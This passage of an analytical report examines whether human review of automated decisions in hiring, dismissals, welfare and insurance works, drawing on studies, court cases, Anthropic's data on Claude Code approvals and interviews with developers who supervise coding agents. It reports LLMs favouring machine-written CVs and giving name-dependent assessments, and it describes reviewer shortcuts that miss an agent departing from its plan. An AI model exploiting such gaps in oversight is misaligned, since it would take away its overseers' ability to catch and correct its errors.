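To see how this could affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. In each pool, five people competed for four interview places with two CVs each, one with their own summary and one with the model's. Depending on the occupation, the CVs with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Without bias, each version would get two of the four places on average. With a 60% advantage, the CVs with the model's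 summary get about 2.5 places and the others about 1.5.

The simulation probably overstates the effect in an ordinary pool, because it compared applicants with copies of themselves. Real candidates differ in experience, so the wording of a summary should matter less. "Self-preference" may also be too narrow a name for the bias. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, so some of the bias may be a preference for polished machine prose in general.

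A recruiter with the final say wouldn't discover any of this from the shortlist, because she would see four well-written CVs from qualified people. The employer can do more by changing the model's instructions. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, the gap fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced it to between 23 and 30 points. Choosing more randomly could also shrink the gap, so an employer would need to check that the panel still recognised the better candidate.

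All nine models in this study belong to the GPT-4o generation or earlier. Many employers have already replaced them, so the 23% to 60% measured here may be too high or too low for their successors. Castleman and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer the latest either. But the same model had written both CVs in each pair, so a preference for its own writing couldn't affect the choice.

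### The same applicant under another name

Many recruiters read a model-written summary instead of the CV. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million such summaries with four small or older models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. They changed only the applicant's name, using names associated with men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit for the job.

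The factual sentences hardly changed when the applicant's name did. The assessment usually changed little too, but in a small share of cases it changed a lot. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's. When the name was a Black man's, it described the same career as experience in "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability".

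Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the applicants out of ten. When the scoring model saw only the assessment, changing the applicant's name moved the score across a pass mark of six in 9% to 10% of comparisons. With the full summary, which includes the facts as well as the assessment, the figure was about 4%, close to the 3% to 6% for the original CV. On this measure, a reader of the full summary is therefore not much worse off than a reader of the CV.

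The two kinds of material also produced different patterns of unfairness. Scores based on the full CV consistently favoured some groups, but scores based on the assessment alone didn't. With those scores, the system would have passed an audit that compared group averages, even though individual applicants were winning and losing places because of their names. Names weren't the only cause of the large swings, since between 72% and 88% of them occurred in cases where the assessment also changed a lot when the model was rerun with the same name.

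This suggests a simple way to decide where a human reviewer is needed. The employer can run the model twice on each applicant and send the reviewer the cases where the two results differ. The experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would judge those cases better, because it tested only models and not human resources staff.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court finds out whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a jailed one would have, just as an employer doesn't find out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can't solve it by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the record.

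Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, partly solved this problem. The courts they studied assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The behavior of the additional people whom lenient judges released suggests how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. A large employer could use the same method by randomly assigning applicants to recruiters with higher and lower standards, but it would still learn nothing about applicants whom even the most lenient recruiter rejected.

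The employer has to decide what counts as a good result for the people it does hire. Hoffman and colleagues used how long people stayed, which matters a lot in jobs with high turnover. But a poor worker may stay because nobody else will hire him, and an excellent one may leave for a better job. A manager who overruled the test to hire someone quicker or kinder to customers would look like a bad judge if that person left early. Agreement with experts is no better a measure, since software that agreed with them perfectly would repeat all their mistakes.

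These measures also all assess hiring from the employer's point of view. A company that hires ten good people out of 500 applicants has done well by its own standards, even if it rejected, for no sound reason, fifty others who were just as good. Length of service among the ten hires doesn't show whether anyone considered those fifty fairly, which is what matters to them.

### What the person would have to know

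A human reviewer can notice relevant facts that the software lacks, but she also notices irrelevant ones, such as an applicant's charm or resemblance to someone she once had to dismiss, and she may find it hard to tell the two apart. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make this distinction in their account of judges, who can take in both unrecorded facts and "noise". Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model trained only to imitate judges made better release decisions than the judges did, which suggests that much of what the judges added to their usual criteria was noise.

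Angelova and colleagues, also covered in the review, studied 62 judges and found that a minority did make better decisions than the algorithm they were overruling. Both groups of judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better group used it well. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files mentioned aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will cause trouble.

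The clearest case for human review comes from child protection. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child welfare hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the score when the system displayed an incorrect one, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could tell something was wrong, presumably because they had other information about the family.

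None of the four field studies of hiring and admissions found anything as clear. Hoffman and colleagues looked for signs that managers' judgment was better than the test and found that, on average, it was worse. The admissions officers could read recommendation letters that the models weren't given, but it is unknown whether this led to better choices. The other two experiments didn't measure how well the AI's own decisions would have turned out.

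All four also concern people the decision-maker barely knew. A hiring manager meets a stranger for perhaps half an hour, but a manager considering a dismissal may have worked with the person for years. She is far more likely to know about the four weeks spent training new starters, so hiring managers' poor record may not carry over to dismissals. The record on dismissals may also be worse, because years of working together produce grudges and favourites as well as knowledge.

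An employer could find out by asking managers to write down the reason for each override before it takes effect. Someone could check a reason like "He was training new starters in March" against the roster, but couldn't check "not a good fit". After a year, the employer could compare how overrides with checkable reasons had turned out against the rest, at least for the people it had kept.

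## Records of deployed systems: override rates, review times and later reversals

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups. A clerk who disagreed with the result could change it only by entering a justification in the system. The labour ministry counted these changes, which gave it a record of clerks' ordinary work with real claimants that no laboratory can offer. But nobody had planted errors in the results, as researchers can in an experiment, so the ministry didn't know which results the clerks should have changed.

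### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

The score used 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age, gender and length of unemployment, came from the person's registration, and the clerk filled in the rest during an interview. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the clerk had to choose one of 22 set answers to record what the person said about their main obstacle to finding work. The software gave each answer up to eight points and used the total to propose a "profile".

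HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The first was for people likely to find work soon and mainly offered job placement. The second gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Many people in the third had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, and in practice the job centres had very little for them. A score that put someone in the third profile could therefore close off most of the state's help in getting back to paid work.

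Using the ministry's data, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that staff accepted 99.4% of the proposed profiles in the first six months. Just over half of the staff who did the profiling never changed a result, and in almost a third of the job centres nobody did. The 0.6% override rate that commentators quote is therefore accurate, but only for that period. Staff later changed more profiles, though still fewer than 4%.

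According to AlgorithmWatch, the rate was low because clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Having to justify changes also discouraged clerks from making them, because accepting the profile required no explanation.

Some clerks noticed results that seemed wrong and let them pass. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one member of staff at each of 190 job centres, and a third said they usually or always left such results alone. Only 18% said they always corrected them, 40% usually did, 9% did so about half the time, 24% usually left them alone and 9% never changed them.

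A rough calculation from these answers suggests that clerks corrected somewhat more than half of the results they thought wrong. If they had done the same in 2014, an override rate of 0.6% would mean that they disagreed with only about one profile in a hundred. That is hard to reconcile with the 44% of job centres that told the government profiling was useless in their daily work. Perhaps clerks were more timid in the first months than they remembered five years later, or seldom considered whether the result was right.

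Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, which the ministry's count missed. A clerk who wanted a person in the second profile could choose a different one of the 22 obstacles so that the software would assign that profile. The system would then log an accepted proposal, although the clerk had in effect made the decision. AlgorithmWatch also reports that practice varied from office to office. In many places the computer's decision was final, but in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

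It is also unclear what would have counted as a wrong profile. The ministry decided in advance roughly how many people should be in each group, then adjusted the formula until the shares matched. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues concluded that the data were unreliable and that the ministry had misapplied the statistical model. A clerk could see that a particular woman would benefit from a training course, but her score was partly a way of rationing courses, so it could not be correct or incorrect in the way a pick rate can.

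Unemployed people had no right to challenge their profiles, and the ministry kept the questions and scoring secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won a court case over them. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. The Constitutional Tribunal then ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data it used. The government abolished profiling the following year. Clerks had been able to correct any individual profile for five years, but ending the system took action by auditors, campaigners and judges.

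### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide by itself that people had defrauded the state's unemployment insurance. MiDAS applied fixed rules and was no more sophisticated than the Polish score.

MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what employers reported, and one of its methods was bound to produce false alarms. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread a person's income for a quarter evenly across every week. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits for the other eight, this method would assign her $500 in each of the 13 weeks. She would then appear to have hidden $500 a week for the eight weeks she was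 on benefits.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to reply. Certain answers, or failure to return the form, automatically led to a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. The claimant had 30 days to contest the finding before it became final. After that, the agency could demand the money back, withhold tax refunds and garnish wages. The penalty could be 400% of the overpayment, according to the Associated Press (2017), so a person who had supposedly received $1,000 too much could face a demand for $5,000, including repayment.

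Many people worked on these cases later, but none had the job of checking the finding. According to testimony summarised in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), the head of a collections unit had no power to stop collection. When claimants rang with questions about the finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its freephone numbers. Staff in the bankruptcy unit assembled files to help the attorney general's office oppose the cancellation of claimants' debts, without reviewing the documents in them.

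Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules that led to fraud findings and that the agency did not follow his advice. The agency's director switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make a fraud finding at all, and she replied that the agency could find no such limit in the regulations.

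### What the investigators added

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every fraud finding from this period that the claimant had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and they allow a rare comparison between decisions made with and without a person involved.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
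|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts give the error rate as 93%. That figure comes from a first review of part of the cases, and the completed review supersedes it. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first review. The Associated Press says it covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) still gives 93% for the whole period.

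Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency has an interest in describing the cases this way. But an investigator should be able to tell a mistake from fraud by talking to the claimant, and a form with set answers is a poor way to find out.

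Cases weren't assigned to the investigators at random, and the review covered only cases that had ended in a penalty, so the 22,589 cases don't include any flagged claimants whom an investigator cleared. We therefore can't conclude that the investigators halved the error rate.

The published results fit excellent reviewers and useless ones equally well. Suppose the cases that went to investigators were originally as bad as the others, with 85% of the accusations wrong, and that the investigators never cleared anyone guilty. To end up with 44% wrong, they must have cleared 86% of the wrongly accused. But if the computer passed on cases with stronger evidence, of which only 44% were wrong to begin with, the investigators could have approved every accusation unread and produced the same figure. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many people the investigators cleared.

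Investigators at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency left in place almost 10,000 fraud findings that the agency later withdrew. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the finding was reversed because wages had been averaged over a quarter. This was agency practice until the Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator could have read the whole file, applied the practice correctly and still confirmed a false accusation. To avoid that error, she would have had to doubt the rule or ask the employer for weekly figures, which the agency says employers were often reluctant to supply.

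(Because of that reluctance, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer provided a weekly breakdown. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have worked while claiming, and the reversal rate overstates the number who were innocent by an unknown amount.)

Other reversals came closer to what people expect of a human reviewer. In 15% of them, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the decisive information had arrived after the decision and was already in the file. In these two groups, more than 1,500 cases in total, a phone call or a second look at the file was enough to reverse the decision.

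Michigan's legislature responded with a law that forbids the agency to find fraud without human verification. This rules out the worse of the two procedures in the table, but not the other, which already involved a person.

### What people lost and what they got back

The agency reversed 43,928 findings in all, or about 70% of those it reviewed, and set aside $20.8 million for refunds, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Most of the people it cleared probably got no money, because the agency had never collected any from them. In the interim figures, only 13% of the reversals led to refunds, which averaged about $800.

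The refunds covered the money the agency had taken but not the harm that followed. Carr lists garnished wages, repossessed cars, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies, and adds that some people were still failing credit checks years later. Democrats in the state legislature complained that the refunds left out late-payment charges and court costs. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began, a state court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in a class action, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

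In *Cahoo*, the district court let a claim against the agency's director and Geskey proceed because the questionnaires did not tell people what they had supposedly done wrong. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2023, so the two officials did not have to pay. It held that they had not violated any clearly established law and did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and the agency had given each of them notice and a chance to appeal months or years before it took any money.

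### The people who never appealed

The court's reasoning gives weight to the right to appeal, which few people used. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7%, and nobody appealed the other 62,784. The agency later judged 70% of those unappealed findings to be wrong.

Counting successful appeals would have greatly understated the system's error rate. Even if all 4,955 claimants who appealed had won, the apparent error rate would have been 7%. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them, a figure that includes disputes unrelated to fraud. Applying that rate to the majority who did not appeal would also have produced far too low an estimate.

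People with a good case have more reason to appeal, but to do so they must open the letter, understand it and act within 30 days. The four *Cahoo* plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency flagged them, and they lost money only much later, after the deadline to protest had passed. People who did appeal faced a backlog, which FOX 17 (2016), reporting on a state audit, puts at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

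### 1.2 seconds per sign-off

Neither Poland nor Michigan published how long its staff spent on a case. The clearest measurement of review time comes from medical claims in American health insurance, not from decisions about jobs or benefits. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal documents from the insurer Cigna about PxDx, a system that checked whether a treatment matched the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When it didn't, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

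That adds up to about 100 hours of work for 300,000 decisions. The doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully in that time, but not many. If they had spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred, they would have had no time for the other 99.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software and not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the review happens after treatment. The last point matters to patients, although they may still get the bill. The first does little to show that the doctor's signature reflects a real review. When matching two codes is enough to settle a claim, the software makes the decision and the doctor adds nothing to it, and when a claim calls for medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is too little time to exercise any.

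Review time is useful even when nobody knows which decisions were right, because it sets an upper limit on how much a reviewer can have examined. It doesn't set a lower limit, since a clerk may keep a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent asks for sign-off much more often than a benefits system does, because a single task can involve dozens of actions. The best available records come from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission.

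Users can also let the agent proceed without asking. In Anthropic's data, newcomers approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with many hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this to mean that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

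This is plausible, and it may well be an improvement. A person who has stopped reading the requests loses little by switching them off, and can attend to the direction of the work instead. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would cause more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. Interruptions also don't measure how many mistakes users let through.

A programmer is well placed to supervise an agent by interrupting it, because he sees the result within minutes, can usually undo it, and suffers if it is bad. Little of this applies to a manager whose agent handles dismissals, because it is too late to interrupt the agent once it has sent the letter.

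### How to interpret an override rate

A refusal rate of 7% for coding agents and an override rate of 0.6% in Poland don't show that programmers are more careful than Polish clerks, because the rate also depends on how good the proposals are:

override rate = (share of proposals that are wrong × share of those overridden) + (share that are sound × share of those overridden)

Suppose reviewers override 1% of an AI's proposals, or 10 out of 1,000. The table shows how this could affect the people concerned, depending on how many proposals were wrong.

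| Wrong proposals, of 1,000 | Wrong ones left if all 10 overrides were right | Wrong ones left if all 10 overrides were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 200 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

If 20% of the proposals are wrong, an override rate of 1% means the reviewers missed at least 95% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, the same rate could reflect perfect review, or it could come from reviewers who missed every error and overrode only sound decisions. A high rate is not reassuring by itself either. In the European experiment, professionals were as likely to overrule a fair AI as a discriminating one.

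To interpret an override rate, an outsider first needs an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. To produce it, someone other than the reviewers being assessed has to decide a random sample of cases afresh. The sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, which contain the errors she missed, as well as cases where she disagreed, which contain the errors she introduced.

An outsider also needs to know what the organisation counted. Polish clerks could change a result by changing an answer, which did not count as an override. Michigan's review left out everyone an investigator had cleared. In the courier and ride-hailing disputes over Uber and Ola, judges had to examine the facts behind a company's statement that a person had taken part in the decision.

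Appeals add information if the organisation reports how many people the decision affected, how many of them appealed and how many won. The success rate alone describes only those who appealed. To learn about the others, the organisation has to reopen some cases that nobody appealed, as Michigan eventually did with all such cases.

If the agency had reopened 20 randomly chosen computer-only findings in early 2014, it could have expected to reverse about 17, at the rate it later found, and would not have had to wait to learn of the problem. But this assumes that the reviewers would have asked employers for weekly wages. If they had averaged wages over the quarter, as the agency did then, they would have confirmed many of the false findings and reported that the system worked.

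## Interviews and surveys: what reviewers say about their own control

A log can show that a reviewer agreed with the software 99 times in 100, but researchers have to ask her to learn whether she was convinced, rushed or afraid of her supervisor. Her answers are good evidence of her reasons, the pressure she is under and how much control she believes she has. But she can't reliably say how much the software changed her decisions, because she would have to know what she would have decided without it. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some people who called the AI's advice unimportant had shifted their choices a long way towards it.

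### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people who recruit staff in the United States, for about an hour each, between September and December 2025. All had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in hiring. The researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, to compare what they said about their control with the work they described.

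Most said that they made the decisions themselves. One director of recruitment, with 27 years' experience, said "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring". He then described how his team prepares for a vacancy. Google's Gemini transcribes a conversation with the hiring manager and sorts it into themes. The AI then uses these themes to generate the interview questions and the rubric, the criteria for scoring candidates. The team changes little afterwards. Once, the seventh item on a rubric didn't belong there, and nobody noticed in time. His staff later asked him whether they should have asked candidates about it.

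Another recruiter has an AI note-taker summarise each candidate's answers and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. He said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to the full transcript. A manager who decides from that file would notice an omission only if she had been at the interview.

A third reviewer uses an AI agent to screen applications and moves the 15% it approves to the next stage "almost blindly". She said she still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one". But she is just as responsible for the other 85%, and being responsible for those applications doesn't mean she has read them. Her position resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

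Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring, because it shapes the criteria and the information before anyone makes a decision. They see a contradiction in a recruiter who said an interview tool makes no decisions, yet used it to find everything a candidate had said about pay. But the recruiter was using the tool to search, which may not have influenced anything. AI-written rubrics are a stronger example, because a rubric determines which qualities count for every candidate. But recruiters copied rubrics from old templates before AI, and the study's interviews can't show that the AI's versions led to different hires. An employer could test this by having interviewers score the same recorded interviews twice, once with the AI's rubric and once with an experienced recruiter's.

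In the study's clearest case of AI changing an outcome, the chief executive in charge welcomed the change. She had not wanted to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew, but ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did well on take-home tests, and she made the hire. She concluded that ChatGPT was "not biased", though it may have had no information about that connection.

An AI-written rubric also undermines the practice of having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Surati and colleagues suggest a version of this for recruiters, who would explain their reasoning before seeing any AI-generated content. But if AI wrote the interview questions and scoring criteria, a recruiter who judges first is still applying the AI's criteria. To avoid this, she would have to start reasoning on her own at the job description stage.

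### Pressure to use it, and what recruiters lose

Many of the recruiters had not freely chosen to work this way. One company's goals for the following year included using AI to be more productive, and a manager had told each team member to look for ways to use it more. Other recruiters felt forced to use AI filters because applicants were using AI to send out far more applications, some for jobs unrelated to their experience.

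They also stopped trusting polished CVs. One regarded words in bold type as a "yellow flag", and others relied on "gut instinct" or "vibe checks" to judge whether someone would fit the company's culture. Several of them thought AI could not make this judgement, but an employer would also find bias hardest to detect here, because there is no record to check the judgement against. Applicants may be at a disadvantage whether or not they use AI to write their summaries, because the language models tested by Xu and colleagues favoured machine-written summaries, which these recruiters distrust.

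Several recruiters worried about losing their skills. One used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". Another, with one year's experience, was trying to rely on ChatGPT less because she wanted always to be able to do her job without it. When asked which tasks she should not give to AI, she couldn't think of any.

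According to Surati and colleagues, the loss of skill was worst among junior recruiters. "Loss" may be the wrong word for a recruiter who started a year ago and never learned to screen applicants by hand. That recruiter could find it harder to notice a bad rubric than a director who had written rubrics for decades. But the evidence is a handful of remarks, some by senior staff about their juniors, and nobody tested anyone's skills. Some recruiters also reported learning from AI, including one who picked up Excel formulas that she can now write herself.

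The researchers describe the efficiency gains as marginal, but recruiters disagreed about them. One said AI saved "60% of your day", while another said that nobody's numbers had "gone through the roof" and that more new hires were leaving. Most of the quotations about poor returns come from the second recruiter, so the finding of marginal gains depends heavily on one person's experience.

The study has other limits. The recruiters described past work from memory, three withheld details because of company policy, and all were in the United States. The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn to get 19 of their 22 interviews, and they excluded anyone who didn't use generative AI, so the results don't show how common any of these habits are.

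The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* shows a similar mismatch among British employers, drawing on more than 30 that talked to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. One case study describes a manager trained to review every candidate's score. The software marks candidates red, amber or green. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. If asked whether she reviews candidates herself, she could honestly say yes because she would be thinking of the greens.

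### Developers who check the plan and skip the work

Software developers have more experience supervising AI agents than recruiters do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

The reviewers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files it must not delete, and worked out a plan with it, often splitting a large job into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked. This is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's view that experienced users of its coding agent watch and step in. The reviewers may have watched so little because the tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly.

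The developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. If they asked the agent for a correction, it might alter something else too, so they had to review everything again. They took shortcuts to cope, and each has a rough equivalent in the invented warehouse.

| Developers' shortcut | What it can miss | What the warehouse manager might do |
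|---|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its work | Steps where the agent departed from the plan | Check that the dismissal policy is sound, but not how the software applied it |
| Accept code that passes its tests | Errors that no test covers | Confirm that the pick rate is below the limit |
| Skim the output and the agent's summary | Details | Read only the paragraph of reasons |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Anything the reviewer doesn't know | Approve a dismissal at a site she has never visited |

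The manager would miss the four weeks of training with any of these shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair to the developers, but it doesn't help a worker whose case needed the full check.

Some developers checked more of the code. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," he said. He had the time, information and authority to review the code, but by his own account he lacked the competence.

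Developers can at least run the code. One developer argued that people could stop reading an agent's code if they took full responsibility for the tests it had to pass. In hiring, the closest equivalent to a test is the rubric, and the director's team had let AI write that too. These 17 people were experienced and mostly worked at well-funded firms, so reviewers with less expertise or time would probably find the work harder.

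### Polls of managers

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how often managers hand over decisions entirely, but a much larger survey in July 2025 seemed to. In *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire*, Gilman (2025) reported for Fortune that about 60% of managers relied on AI for decisions about the people under them. Of those managers, 78% used it to decide on raises, 77% on promotions, 66% on layoffs and 64% on terminations.

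Resume Builder's *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired* reports a survey of 1,342 American managers, which the careers website commissioned from the online polling platform Pollfish. Five percent said they "allow AI to make decisions without human input" all the time, 16% often and 24% sometimes.

That group appears to include only managers who use AI to manage people, about 61% of the sample. The 21% would then be about 13% of all the managers, or roughly 170 people. The write-up also doesn't specify what kind of decision they meant. Nearly all of them used AI to create training materials, so a manager who let ChatGPT choose the topics for a course could have answered yes. The summary at the top of the page describes these as "final decisions", which readers will naturally take to include dismissals.

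ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026) is a more specific survey, also conducted through Pollfish, in July 2026. It covered 1,000 managers at American firms with more than 500 employees, all of whom used AI to help make decisions about their staff. Of these managers, 59% used AI to help decide layoffs. The survey also found that 43% had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review, and 17% did so often or all the time. If the 59% and the 43% are both shares of the whole sample, nearly three in four of those who used AI for layoffs had let it decide one alone. That is hard to believe of large companies, where layoffs usually go through a personnel department. Some managers may have meant only that they accepted the AI's choice without checking it, and that somebody else handled the rest.

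In the same poll, 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but a manager can't disagree with a recommendation they haven't reviewed. Among those very confident in the AI's layoff decisions, 80% had let it decide unsupervised, compared with 3% of those with no confidence.

Both companies serve job seekers and gain attention from alarming results. Neither reports a margin of error or explains how well its online sample represents managers. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of managers highlights the widespread use and potential risks* (2025), written by two employment lawyers, introduces the earlier poll with "If a recent survey is to be believed". The polls are decent evidence that some managers ask chatbots whom to dismiss and that many have had no training in it, but their percentages aren't reliable enough to estimate how many workers this affects.

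OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a stronger survey, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, with samples designed to be representative. It covers software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, whether or not the software uses AI. Of the managers whose firms used such tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and more autonomy. Yet 27% reported that people couldn't follow the software's logic, and 28% that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Like the recruiters, many managers felt that the tools had increased their control, but the survey didn't check whether their decisions were any better.

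### What workers want

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults, reached by random dialling, whether they would be willing to take a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules. Eighty percent said no and 15% said yes. Presumably few of them had ever had such a supervisor, so the answers reflect expectations rather than experience.

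Doubts about accuracy explain only part of the resistance. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a European Union survey from spring 2024, 53% of respondents agreed that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace. Euronews (2025) reports that only 16% in the same survey accepted using AI to fire workers automatically. So at least 37% thought AI could make accurate decisions at work but did not accept automatic firing. They may have doubted its accuracy on dismissals in particular, or wanted a person to answer for the decision even if the AI was right.

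The highest figure comes from a 2026 poll by the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, in which 95% supported requiring "a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues affecting individual workers and their employment (People's World, *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*). The federation campaigns for such rules, and every worker protection in the poll won at least 75% support, so the exact number means little. Independent polls lean the same way. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 71% of Americans opposed AI making a final hiring decision and 7% favoured it.

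Most of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed would say they already make the final decision. A law that required only that a human make the final decision would not change who writes the rubric or reads the transcript.

People also seem less worried about the earlier stages. Pew Research Center found more mixed views on using AI to review applications, and people in the ICO's research were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs and uses an automated assessment to measure applicants' personality traits. Most of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants could be rejected at this early stage.

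## Court rulings and statutes: what counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an EU employer that lets an automated test reject most of its applicants must consider it. Judges who apply the article have to define what counts as a human decision. In a few disputes they have also pressed companies to explain what their human reviewers did, and Uber, for example, could explain little.

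### "Based solely on automated processing"

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissals and rejected job applications easily meet the last condition, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The court treats the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

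There are three exceptions. An employer may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is rarely a safe basis in employment, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. Article 22 normally requires human involvement before a decision is made, but under the contract and consent exceptions the applicant or worker has only a right to appeal to a human afterwards.

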